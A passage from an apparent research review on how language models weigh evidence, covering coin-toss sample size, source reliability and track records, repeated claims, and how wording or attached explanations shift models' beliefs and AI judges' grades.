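To test the account, Li and colleagues altered some models' *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They took the average difference between the activations after records with 75% heads and those after records with 25% heads, and added it at the end of another record. This changed the probability of heads about as much as a real difference between records would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the artificial change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 42% of the effect of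 a real record. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the artificial change. The artificial change apparently shrank more than the real effect after new tosses because no tosses in the text supported it.

Qwen3.8-27B fits this pattern less well. It kept 34–61% of the artificial change after sixteen tosses, compared with 29% of a real record's effect. This difference might arise because most of its layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of accessing each earlier word directly, but it is also newer than the other two models, which could matter too.

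In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from all the text that came after the record. The model had processed the last 16 tosses while the first 48 were still visible, so it could have carried a total forward, but the record's influence on the estimate fell to 34% of its former size and its worth fell to 29%. This supports the idea that the model rereads the tosses, but it doesn't rule out a separate internal store of how much evidence there was.

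Before running the mid-sized models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smallest ones. Their broad predictions, that the question and the form of the evidence would affect a belief's worth, were correct in five of six cases. Their more specific predictions about the pattern were correct in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate.

These results all concern the bias of a coin, where the evidence is easy to count, and nearly all of the poor ones come from answers without reasoning. A reader can't count the evidence in three newspaper articles the same way, so it is unclear whether written reasoning would help as much there. The study also measures how strongly a belief resists new evidence, whereas Tversky and Griffin asked their students how sure they were of a claim after a small or a large sample. A model could revise its old estimate too readily and still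 know that 15 heads in 25 tosses are better evidence of a bias than 4 in 5.

No one appears to have directly replicated Tversky and Griffin's experiment on current language models. Li and colleagues cite it for the distinction between strength and weight, but do not repeat it. There therefore seem to be no published coefficients for strength and sample size in models to compare with those in people.

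### Other experiments with growing samples

An earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), came to a more favourable conclusion. It measured the probability that small open models give to "heads" as the next word after a list of coin flips. Before any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling the models how often the coin lands heads had little effect on those not trained to follow instructions, which mostly kept giving heads 60–80% whatever rate the prompt gave. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips made Llama-3.1-8B much more accurate and more flips helped further, though even 100 did not bring it to the right probability. In a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference.

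Gupta and colleagues then used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They described the models' answers with a rule that multiplies the running totals of heads and tails by a constant γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian counting has γ = 1, but the best-fitting values for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

Gupta and colleagues describe the models as updating in a Bayesian way with a slight discount on older flips, but the discount has a large effect on how much a long record can count. Under this rule, the totals level off at

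1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

flips, however long the list is. For γ = 0.91, the limit is about 11 flips, and for γ = 0.31 it is less than one and a half. A model with either value would follow recent flips in the right direction but gain almost nothing from a large sample.

However, forgetting old flips makes sense if the coin might change, as it did in these sequences. Li and colleagues told their models that the probability was fixed, and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B then treated 64 tosses as if they were 17, as measured by the probability it gave the next symbol. Gupta and colleagues' figure for the same model, 0.47, implies that any number of flips would count as at most about two. Telling the models that the coin was fixed may not fully explain this difference, because the two studies also laid out the tosses differently.

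Li and colleagues' results also help explain why flips had more influence than a stated bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rise of 10 points in the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses raised the next-symbol probability by about 7 points, while the same rise in a stated probability hardly changed it. When the model instead had to say how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, the stated probability had almost its full effect and the record had almost none. A tester who used only one of these measures would reach the wrong conclusion about which kind of evidence the model uses.

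In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues also showed models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and recorded each model's probability of heads after every flip. The smaller of their seven models stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models may have been choosing the likelier answer rather than overreacting to the evidence, because the prompt said "Predict the next flip" and offered heads and tails as answers. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the best prediction is heads even though its probability is only about 0.75, so a model trying to give the best prediction could put nearly all its probability on "heads".

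In *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026), models predicted an unknown curve from a set of points, and their confidence did not rise steadily as points were added. That can be reasonable, because a new point that contradicts an early guess should make a model less sure. A test of whether models account for sample size therefore needs to keep the proportion or pattern in the evidence constant while the amount grows.

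### The hospital problem and small studies

Researchers have also given models Kahneman and Tversky's question about whether a larger or a smaller hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The correct answer is the smaller one. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered correctly, but ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard chose the larger hospital on the grounds that it had more births. Most people who get the problem wrong say that the two hospitals would be about the same, so the two models' error was not the usual human one.

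In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, repeating each question 100 times. Three of the questions were about sample size, including the hospital problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to only two. Newer and larger models therefore did better on these puzzles, although size did not help models judge how much 64 coin tosses should count as evidence.

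One possible reason is that the hospital problem has been in textbooks for decades, so a model may already know the answer. The versions researchers write for models stay close to the original. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the 45 and 15 births a day. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) changes them to 100 and 10 births a month, which makes the answer clearer because the smaller hospital is then about ten times as likely as the larger one to pass 60%, rather than about twice as likely. The problem also tests only whether a model knows that small samples vary more. A model can know this and still fail to use it when deciding how far a small sample should change a belief.

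There is little evidence on current models. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) looked for a way to detect fake survey responses by giving the hospital problem and ten other puzzles to 914 people and twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5.0 Opus. A simple classifier could tell the models' answers from people's almost perfectly. But the researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether the newest models solve the hospital problem.

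In practice, it matters more whether models draw conclusions from small studies that only large ones could support. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the studies did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26–73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse. Leaving out a study's limits is a related fault, but a model could do it equally often for trials of 20 patients and of 2,000. To test whether sample size affects a model's summaries, a tester would need to change only the number of patients in a report and check whether the summary makes more cautious claims when the number is smaller.

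## Testing whether the reliability of the source counts

The weight of evidence depends on both its amount and the accuracy of its source. When a prompt states that accuracy, a tester can calculate the correct update. Real sources, such as newspapers and witnesses, don't have a stated accuracy, so a tester can usually say only which of two sources deserves more belief.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

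The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues has two turns. In the first, the model picks a latitude, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each option. In the second, they repeat the question and add the fictional adviser's answer, stating one of six accuracies for the adviser. The advice agrees with the model's first answer, opposes it, or is replaced with "xx". The researchers also either show the model its first answer or replace that answer with "xx", which hides it because the model has no memory of the answer unless the prompt contains it.

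The study came out as a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026. The figures below are from the preprint. The study mainly tests Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025, which answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of conditions.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched answers in 85% of cases after opposing advice and almost never after supporting advice. It switched more often when the opposing adviser's stated accuracy was higher, so the stated accuracy did affect its answers. But on average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Averages of ratios can mislead, but simple differences show the same pattern, with confidence ending up 30 percentage points too low after opposing advice and 5 points too high after supporting advice.

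Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is oversensitive to contradiction in particular. Some of the gap between its reactions to opposing and supporting advice comes from measuring updates in probability rather than log-odds. Suppose a model is 90% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The model's confidence should fall to 79% if the adviser disagrees and rise to 95% if the adviser agrees. A model that doubles every update in log-odds would instead fall to 62% or rise to 98%. Measured in probability, its confidence would change 2.6 times as much as it should after opposing advice and 1.5 times as much after supporting advice, although it overreacts equally to both in log-odds. An equal overreaction could therefore produce much of the reported gap, though probably not all of it.

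Opposing advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy is a cleaner test, because it should not change the model's confidence. The prompt includes an explanation that 50% is random chance. A model that always picks the likelier answer should keep its first answer whenever its confidence in it is higher than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence above which Gemma switched less than half the time. The last two columns convert both thresholds into the factor by which the advice reduces the odds of the first answer.

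| Stated accuracy of opposing adviser | Correct switching point | Gemma's switching point | Correct factor | Factor implied by Gemma's switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 24 |

Gemma responded to an adviser who flips a coin as it should have responded to one who is right 77% of the time. It also overreacted to differences in stated accuracy. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 60% should multiply the factor by 1.5, but it more than tripled the factor in Gemma's answers. This is the opposite of the system neglect that Massey and Wu found in people, who respond too little to the reliability of a signal. The factors are approximate because they come from fitted curves. For example, a switching point of 0.95 instead of 0.96 would reduce the last factor from 24 to 19.

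Gemma would sometimes switch answers even without advice, because of random sampling and small differences between the two prompts. The reported averages imply that it switched in about 12% of cases when the prompt contained neither advice nor its first answer. This figure can't be compared directly with the rate of one half at a confidence of 0.77, because it averages over all answers and Gemma switched more often when it was less confident. But without advice, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer hardly changed, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the effect of the worthless advice.

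Two other models gave similar results on 500 questions per condition. The last three columns show how many percentage points the final confidence was from the correct level.

| Model | Ratio, opposing advice | Ratio, supporting advice | Opposing advice, first answer hidden | Opposing advice, first answer shown | No advice, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 | −30 | +9 | +21 |
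| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | −34 | +1 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | −31 | −25 | +14 |

### When the model can see its earlier answer

The version that shows the model its earlier answer is closer to normal use, because in an ordinary conversation that answer stays in the text. When Gemma 3 12B saw its own answer and received no advice, its confidence was 21 points too high and it never switched answers. When it received opposing advice, it switched in 39% of cases if its answer was visible, compared with 85% if its answer was hidden.

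The two errors can cancel out. In Gemma 3 27B, opposing advice lowered confidence too much and seeing its own answer raised it too much, which left confidence within one point of the correct level on average. A tester who used only ordinary conversations would have concluded that this model weighs opposing advice almost perfectly. In GPT-4o, the overreaction to advice was much larger than the effect of seeing its own answer. Token probabilities were not available for OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, but it too switched less often after opposing advice when it could see its answer (36% of cases) than when it could not (82%).

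Simple copying doesn't explain why a visible answer has this effect. In another task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes presented the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma abandoned these wrong answers in about 75% of cases, compared with 9% for its real ones. The effect persisted when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed all their latitudes, so it doesn't depend on recalling facts from training.

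The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma then switched in 33% of cases with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. Arguably, seeing the earlier answer should matter more when it comes from another model, because a second model's agreement could be some evidence that an answer is right, whereas the model's own answer adds almost nothing to the confidence it had when it gave that answer.

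All of these confidence figures come from token probabilities, and the confidence a model reports may behave differently. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that reported confidence reflects how committed the model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. If so, a fall in reported confidence after criticism could be partly a loss of commitment.

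### Sources that are right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time

A test on newer models gave more mixed results. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, first on their own and then with an added sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option C." For each question, the added sentence always named the same wrong option. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option. They ran the models in May 2026 with reasoning switched off.

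| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

The percentages mean something different here than in the latitude experiment, because many of these questions have more than two options. With ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time is twice as accurate as chance. If sources' errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, this source's choice multiplies the odds of the option it names, relative to any other, by 0.2/(0.8/9), or 2.25. The factor is 9 for a source that is right half the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. With fewer options all three factors are smaller, but the factor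 for the 90% source is always 36 times the factor for the 20% source.

Qwen3-32B showed no sign of responding to that 36-fold difference, and GPT-5.4 showed hardly any. Gemma-4-31B responded strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded only to the most reliable source. Gemma's pattern may be the most reasonable of the four, though it looks the worst if every switch to a wrong answer counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right unaided. When a model that is right less than half the time disagrees with a source that is right 90% of the time, the source is usually the better guide. The test can't show the benefit of following such a source, because the numbered sources always chose a wrong option.

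However, the models couldn't check the stated figures and could reasonably have doubted them, so Ravikiran and Vohra say their results don't establish how much trust would have been right. They also don't report how often an irrelevant sentence makes a model switch to the same wrong option, so rates of a few percent may be noise.

All four models switched more often in response to the words "a subject expert" than to a stated accuracy of 90%, although the margins of error overlap for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be reasonable, since an expert could be right more than 90% of the time. But the models also switched far more often when told that an expert had chosen the option (41% overall) than when told that most people had (12.5%). Qwen3-32B switched almost as often when told that a student had guessed the answer (35%) as when told that an expert had chosen it.

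### Real news outlets

Most sources have a reputation instead of a stated accuracy. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models update more on claims from more reliable news outlets. They selected 132 outlets and scored their reliability with a composite of several existing rating systems. Half of the outlets had high scores and half had low ones. Each half contained equal numbers of very popular, moderately popular and obscure outlets, so popularity was a poor predictor of reliability within the sample.

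Each trial began by asking the model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. After answering, the model was told that one of the outlets had given a particular number, which was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. It was then asked what its answer was now. The study covers about 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The newest of these models date from 2025, and several developers have released at least one new generation since.

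The rank correlation between the size of the update and the reliability of the outlet was 0.03 overall and no higher than 0.06 for any model. The correlation with popularity was 0.07. Both are tiny, but the models apparently responded more to an outlet's popularity than to its reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

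A model could ignore reliability because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the models to rate the outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to update more for reliable sources. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so they had some information about the outlets but often misjudged them. The correlation between updates and the real scores was 0.089. The correlation between updates and the models' own ratings was higher, at 0.46, but still far below 1. The researchers conclude that the models both misjudge sources and fail to apply their own judgements fully.

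That second conclusion is weaker than it looks. The score could not have reached a perfect 1, because the size of an update also depends on how far the claimed number is from the model's first answer. The models also rated the outlets after seeing the claim, so an absurd number could have made a model both rate the outlet lower and keep its first answer. The ratings and updates would then be correlated even if the outlet's name had no effect, and 0.46 would overstate how well the models apply their information about outlets.

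The figures are weak evidence for this. If updates depended on real reliability only through the ratings, the correlation between updates and the real scores should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. It was less than half that. Ratings that changed with the claim as well as the outlet would lower the correlation in this way, but so would ordinary noise in the ratings, because the 0.41 compares outlets rather than individual trials.

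### Could the test itself produce scores near chance?

Several features of the study's design push the scores behind its main result towards chance. One is how much the questions and claims vary. Whatever the source, an answer in the thousands can move much further than a percentage can, and a claim of three times the true value can shift an answer further than an accurate claim can. This variation has nothing to do with the outlets, so it would lower the correlation even for a model that used their reliability well.

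A second measure in the study removes this problem. It compares pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier but different outlets, and counts how often the model moved further for the more reliable outlet. Chance is 0.50, and the 13 models scored 0.51 to 0.52, so varied claims are not the main reason for the low scores.

However, matching doesn't solve the problem of false claims. Four of the five multipliers make the number wrong by a factor of two or three. The model's first answer was already correct in 36.5% of trials, and a model that is confident in a correct answer should keep it whether a respected newspaper or a fringe website contradicts it. The newspaper's claim might reasonably lower the model's confidence more, but the experiment records only the model's best estimate, which can stay the same.

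Ties are a related problem. The answer didn't move at all in 48.4% of trials, and the matched measure counts a tie as half a win for each outlet. If a share t of the pairs are ties and the more reliable outlet wins a share w of the rest, the score is

score = t/2 + (1 − t) × w

With a score of 0.52, the more reliable outlet would have won 54% of the untied pairs if half of all pairs were ties, or 70% if nine in ten were. A large share of ties is plausible, because a pair ties whenever the model keeps its first answer for both outlets, or adopts the claimed number for both after giving the same first answer. The matched comparison therefore can't rule out that the models distinguished between the outlets fairly well in the minority of cases where the outlet made a difference.

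But ties and false claims can't be the whole explanation. With the rating prompt, the same kind of test on the same claims gave a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so updates could vary a good deal from trial to trial in ways the measure detects. Most likely, these models made very little use of an outlet's reliability unless the prompt told them to, and "near chance" somewhat exaggerates how badly they did.

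It is also unclear how much the source should have influenced the models. The ratings describe an outlet's general quality as a source of news, and an unreliable political website may still be right about the number of countries in Africa. Like Jhang's test of "someone said", the experiment can show that a better source should count for more, but not how much more. The low scores don't seem to come from treating the claims as hearsay, since GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini did no better when the prompt said they had found the claim themselves by searching the web.

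Ashkinaze and colleagues also report that larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth but no better at using the reliability of sources. The first claim is mostly right, with one exception among the four pairs of larger and smaller models. The second is too strong, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used reliability slightly better than their smaller versions, with correlations of about 0.06 instead of 0.03 or 0.04. But GPT-5's correlation was only 0.03, so there is no clear trend.

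### Kinds of source and repeated claims

Models do distinguish between sources when the contrast is broader. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers measured the probability of each answer without any sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probabilities shifted. They presented each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour an option based on whether it comes first or second.

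Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked highest overall. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, which is consistent with the previous study, where popular outlets had more influence.

These clear preferences are compatible with the near-zero correlations for real outlets. The models had no information about the fictional subjects and had to choose between two equally plausible claims, so the source was the only basis for choosing. A government office and an anonymous social media account are also much easier to tell apart than two news websites. A model may therefore respond to the kind of source but neglect differences in reliability between sources of the same kind.

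Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repeating a claim could overcome the preference for better sources. One table came from a government agency and the conflicting one from social media users, in three versions:

| How social media supports its claim | Average change in preference from a single post |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two different users each have an identical table | 34 points |
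| One table names both users | 6 points |

The first version should not have changed the models' preferences because, as Good noted, using the same piece of evidence twice adds nothing. Yet repetition alone made every model favour the social media claim over the government one. The second and third versions contain the same evidence, two users who agree, so they should have had the same effect. Instead, the models responded almost entirely to how often the table appeared and hardly at all to how many people vouched for it. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences.

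The study also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the answer significantly contradicted the preference the model had shown in its choices. A model's answers about a source's credibility are therefore an unreliable guide to how much the source influences it, which is another reason for caution about the ratings in the news experiment.

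These models answered without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were exact copies. A person would notice the duplicate at once, and a model that reasons before answering might too. Ten news sites that rewrite the same agency report would be a harder case, because the text may not show that they share a source.

### Irrelevant descriptions of a source

The description of a source can affect a model even when it contains no information about the source's accuracy. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) used a version of Edwards's task in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and another participant draws a chip and reports its colour. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this rate and has to estimate it. The researchers changed only the description of the participant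 across 6,600 English sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

If the main colour makes up a share p of each urn and the participant is truthful with probability q, a report of a red chip has a likelihood ratio of

[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

If 70% of the chips are the main colour and the participant tells the truth 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a reported chip is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, compared with about 2.3 for a chip the model sees itself. If the participant tells the truth only half the time (q = 0.5), the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence.

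The models often set q to exactly 0.5, which discards the report. They did this in 13% of sessions when the prompt gave no description, in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and in 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy. The typical explanation was that race and age were not being taken into account, but ignoring someone's race should leave their report as credible as anyone else's.

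When the models did assess the participant, they trusted Black participants slightly more than white ones. A tester who excluded the 0.5 values as refusals would therefore miss the bias or even find the opposite one. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model discarded 46% of reports from Black participants and 9% of those from white participants. If it assigned everyone else an accuracy of 0.8, the average would be 0.66 for Black participants and 0.77 for white participants.

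This resembles the way irrelevant clues moved people's estimates back to 0.5 in the theft story, although the cause is probably different. Arnold and colleagues attribute the models' behaviour to training that discourages them from using protected characteristics. The models discarded reports roughly twice as often when warned that reports were sometimes inaccurate. When the models learned after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true, the racial gap in trust almost vanished in four of five configurations.

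### Track records

A source's track record is better evidence of its reliability than a description, and it lets a tester calculate roughly how much the source should count. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of two fictional villagers' weekly predictions of which of two levels a river would reach. One villager was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models, which date from late 2024 to 2026, were GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

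All six models used the forecasters' records, giving a new river forecast a probability 15.5 to 41.1 points higher when it came from the better forecaster. The rule used earlier for coins, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives the better forecaster an estimated accuracy of 19/22, or 86%, and the other 50%. If both river levels are equally likely beforehand, the correct gap is therefore about 36 points. Llama 3.3's gap of 15.5 points was less than half that, and Qwen3.5's gap of 41.1 was slightly too large. Guan does not make this comparison, and the correct gap depends on how common the two levels are.

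The main question was whether the models' trust in a good forecaster carried over to other subjects. The villagers also endorsed explanations of local events, such as blaming a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, the forecasting record raised belief in the natural explanations but barely changed belief in the spiritual ones. This may partly be a floor effect, since the models gave spiritual explanations a probability of only 0% to 7% when nobody endorsed them. An endorsement from a source with 86% accuracy multiplies the odds by 6.3, which raises a belief from 50% to 86% but only from 2% to 11%.

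To reduce this problem, Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where everyone accepts that spirits exist. The starting probabilities rose, but the difference between natural and spiritual explanations persisted in four of the five models. Skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits, so this limit on trust may be sensible. But that skill is hardly better evidence of knowledge about fevers, where the models did extend some trust.

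## Testing whether presentation moves belief when the evidence is unchanged

A tester can extend the comparison of plain and vivid reports of coin tosses to other kinds of evidence by giving a model the same facts in several versions that differ in confidence, detail, style or the skill of the advocate. The tester then counts any consistent difference in the model's belief as an effect of presentation.

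It is hard to show that a rewritten version adds no information. Rewriters can easily add new facts, and changes in wording can also be informative. Replacing "is" with "might be" signals that the speaker has doubts, and an explanation can show that its writer looked at the evidence. Confidence and detail can also be real evidence where they correlate with accuracy. An experimenter can remove this correlation by giving true and false claims the same style, but the model isn't told this and may rely on a pattern that holds elsewhere.

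A model that responds to wording may be mistaking fluency for evidence, deferring to the speaker, or treating detail as a sign of knowledge, which can be reasonable. Controls help separate these explanations. If fluency sways the model, then empty text of the same form, or a fluent explanation of a different question, should sway it too. If the model is deferring, the same argument should have less effect when it doesn't come from a user. Trust in detail is harder to identify, but one clue is whether the details help the model tell true claims from false ones.

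### Competing web pages in 2024

An early test used questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no. They told the models to use only this text, and they presented each pair of paragraphs in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

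A paragraph's closeness in meaning to the question predicted its win rate in every model except GPT-4. Its readability score and the number of different words in it did not predict the win rate. Real pages also differ in their facts, so Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end to measure how much a trivial edit changes the win rate. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, generally made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a label saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

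The label contains no evidence about aspartame, so its effect comes only from presentation. The result for references is harder to interpret because references that a model adds to a finished text may be invented. A reader who ignores them could be exercising good judgement or could be indifferent to sources.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so asking a model what would persuade it is a poor substitute for testing it.

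### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

More recently, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* that wording does matter, at least for short false statements. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "The capital of France is London", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

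After each false statement, Du and colleagues asked the model whether the true claim was correct and, separately, whether the false one was. They counted the model as following the statement only if it answered no to the first question and yes to the second. They analyzed only facts that the model got right without the statement, and excluded two models that got too few right, which left 16. For each wording, they tested whether its average rank across these models differed from the rank expected by chance.

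| Followed more often | No clear difference | Followed less often |
|---|---|---|
| Speech aimed at a child | Plain statement | "Might be" |
| Formal language | "Definitely" | "My brother believes" |
| Emotional appeal | "I've heard that" | A question ("Isn't London…?") |
| Appeal to an authority | Informal, poetic or social-media style | A counterfactual ("If Berlin weren't…") |
| A command ("Remember that…") | Sarcasm | |
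| A supposition ("Suppose…") | The claim as background or as part of an "if… then" | |

Several of these differences are sensible. "Might be" and "my brother believes" commit the speaker to less than a plain statement does. "Suppose London is the capital of France" invites the model to answer within the supposition, so a yes may not express a belief. The comparisons of tone are the cleanest. Formal, emotional and child-directed wording all increased acceptance. Formal language may go with reliable sources, but child-directed wording has no obvious bearing on what the capital of France is. Sarcasm reverses a sentence's literal meaning, yet it did not rank clearly below average, which suggests that some models took it literally.

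In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed false statements less often. The instruction-trained Qwen3 models followed them at high rates regardless of size. Instruction training generally made models follow false statements less often, but the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B followed them about 18 percentage points more often than the version without that training.

Du and colleagues suggest that larger models may seem less sensitive to wording only because they are surer of the facts. Suppose some wording triples the odds a model gives a false claim. A model that gave the claim a probability of 30% now gives it 56% and switches its answer from no to yes. A model that gave it 1% now gives it 3% and still answers no, although the wording had the same effect in log-odds. Yes-or-no answers therefore can't show whether a model that kept its answer was less sensitive to the wording or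 surer to begin with. They also produce a ceiling effect in models that accept nearly everything, as the smallest instruction-trained Gemma did.

### Explanations attached to wrong answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, which frequently come with explanations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether these explanations affect the grades. The 14 judge models saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The images included medical scans and charts. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

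The judges saw each answer both alone and with a short supporting explanation written by another model. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were step-by-step reasoning, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows averages over the 14 judges.

| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
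| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges reject about 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers, but also about 11 points fewer correct ones. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling the two apart or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used *signal detection theory*. It treats a judge as having a graded impression of each answer and accepting those above some threshold. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

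d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

d′ measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, and c measures how strict it is. In the table's averages, a plain explanation raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. In Cai and colleagues' judge-by-judge analysis, strictness also fell, by 0.39 on average, and the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

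The judges therefore became more lenient without clearly getting better or worse at telling right from wrong. The rates in the table imply that they were already too lenient without explanations, accepting about 66% of the answers when only 47% were correct. With plain explanations, they accepted about 78%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

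Two controls test whether fluent text is enough to cause this. The first was an empty explanation, a paragraph about examining key visual elements and reaching a reasonable conclusion that never mentioned the actual image or answer. It made the judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. The second was a real explanation borrowed from a different question in the same field. It scored about the same as the matching explanations on automatic measures of fluency, reading level and vocabulary, but it raised c by 0.95. The share of correct answers that the judges rejected rose by 31 percentage points with a borrowed explanation.

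Fluency alone therefore can't explain the leniency. The empty text is an imperfect control because people rated its readability at 3.2 out of 5, compared with about 4.8 for the plausible explanations. But the borrowed explanations scored 4.1 and had an even stronger effect in the opposite direction to the matching ones.

The empty text also gives a baseline for how often judges change their verdicts at random. After calling an answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, a judge accepted it 36–39% of the time with a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time with the empty text.

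Deference to a user is also an unlikely cause, because no user argues with the judge or asks it to agree. The remaining candidate is the specific support that the explanation gives to the answer. Counting this support as evidence would be reasonable if such explanations usually came with correct answers. In this experiment, both correct and wrong answers came with a good explanation, so having one was no evidence that an answer was correct, but the judges had no information that would have shown this. The details of an explanation could still help a judge that checked them against the image, but the lack of a clear gain in d′ suggests that most judges did little checking.

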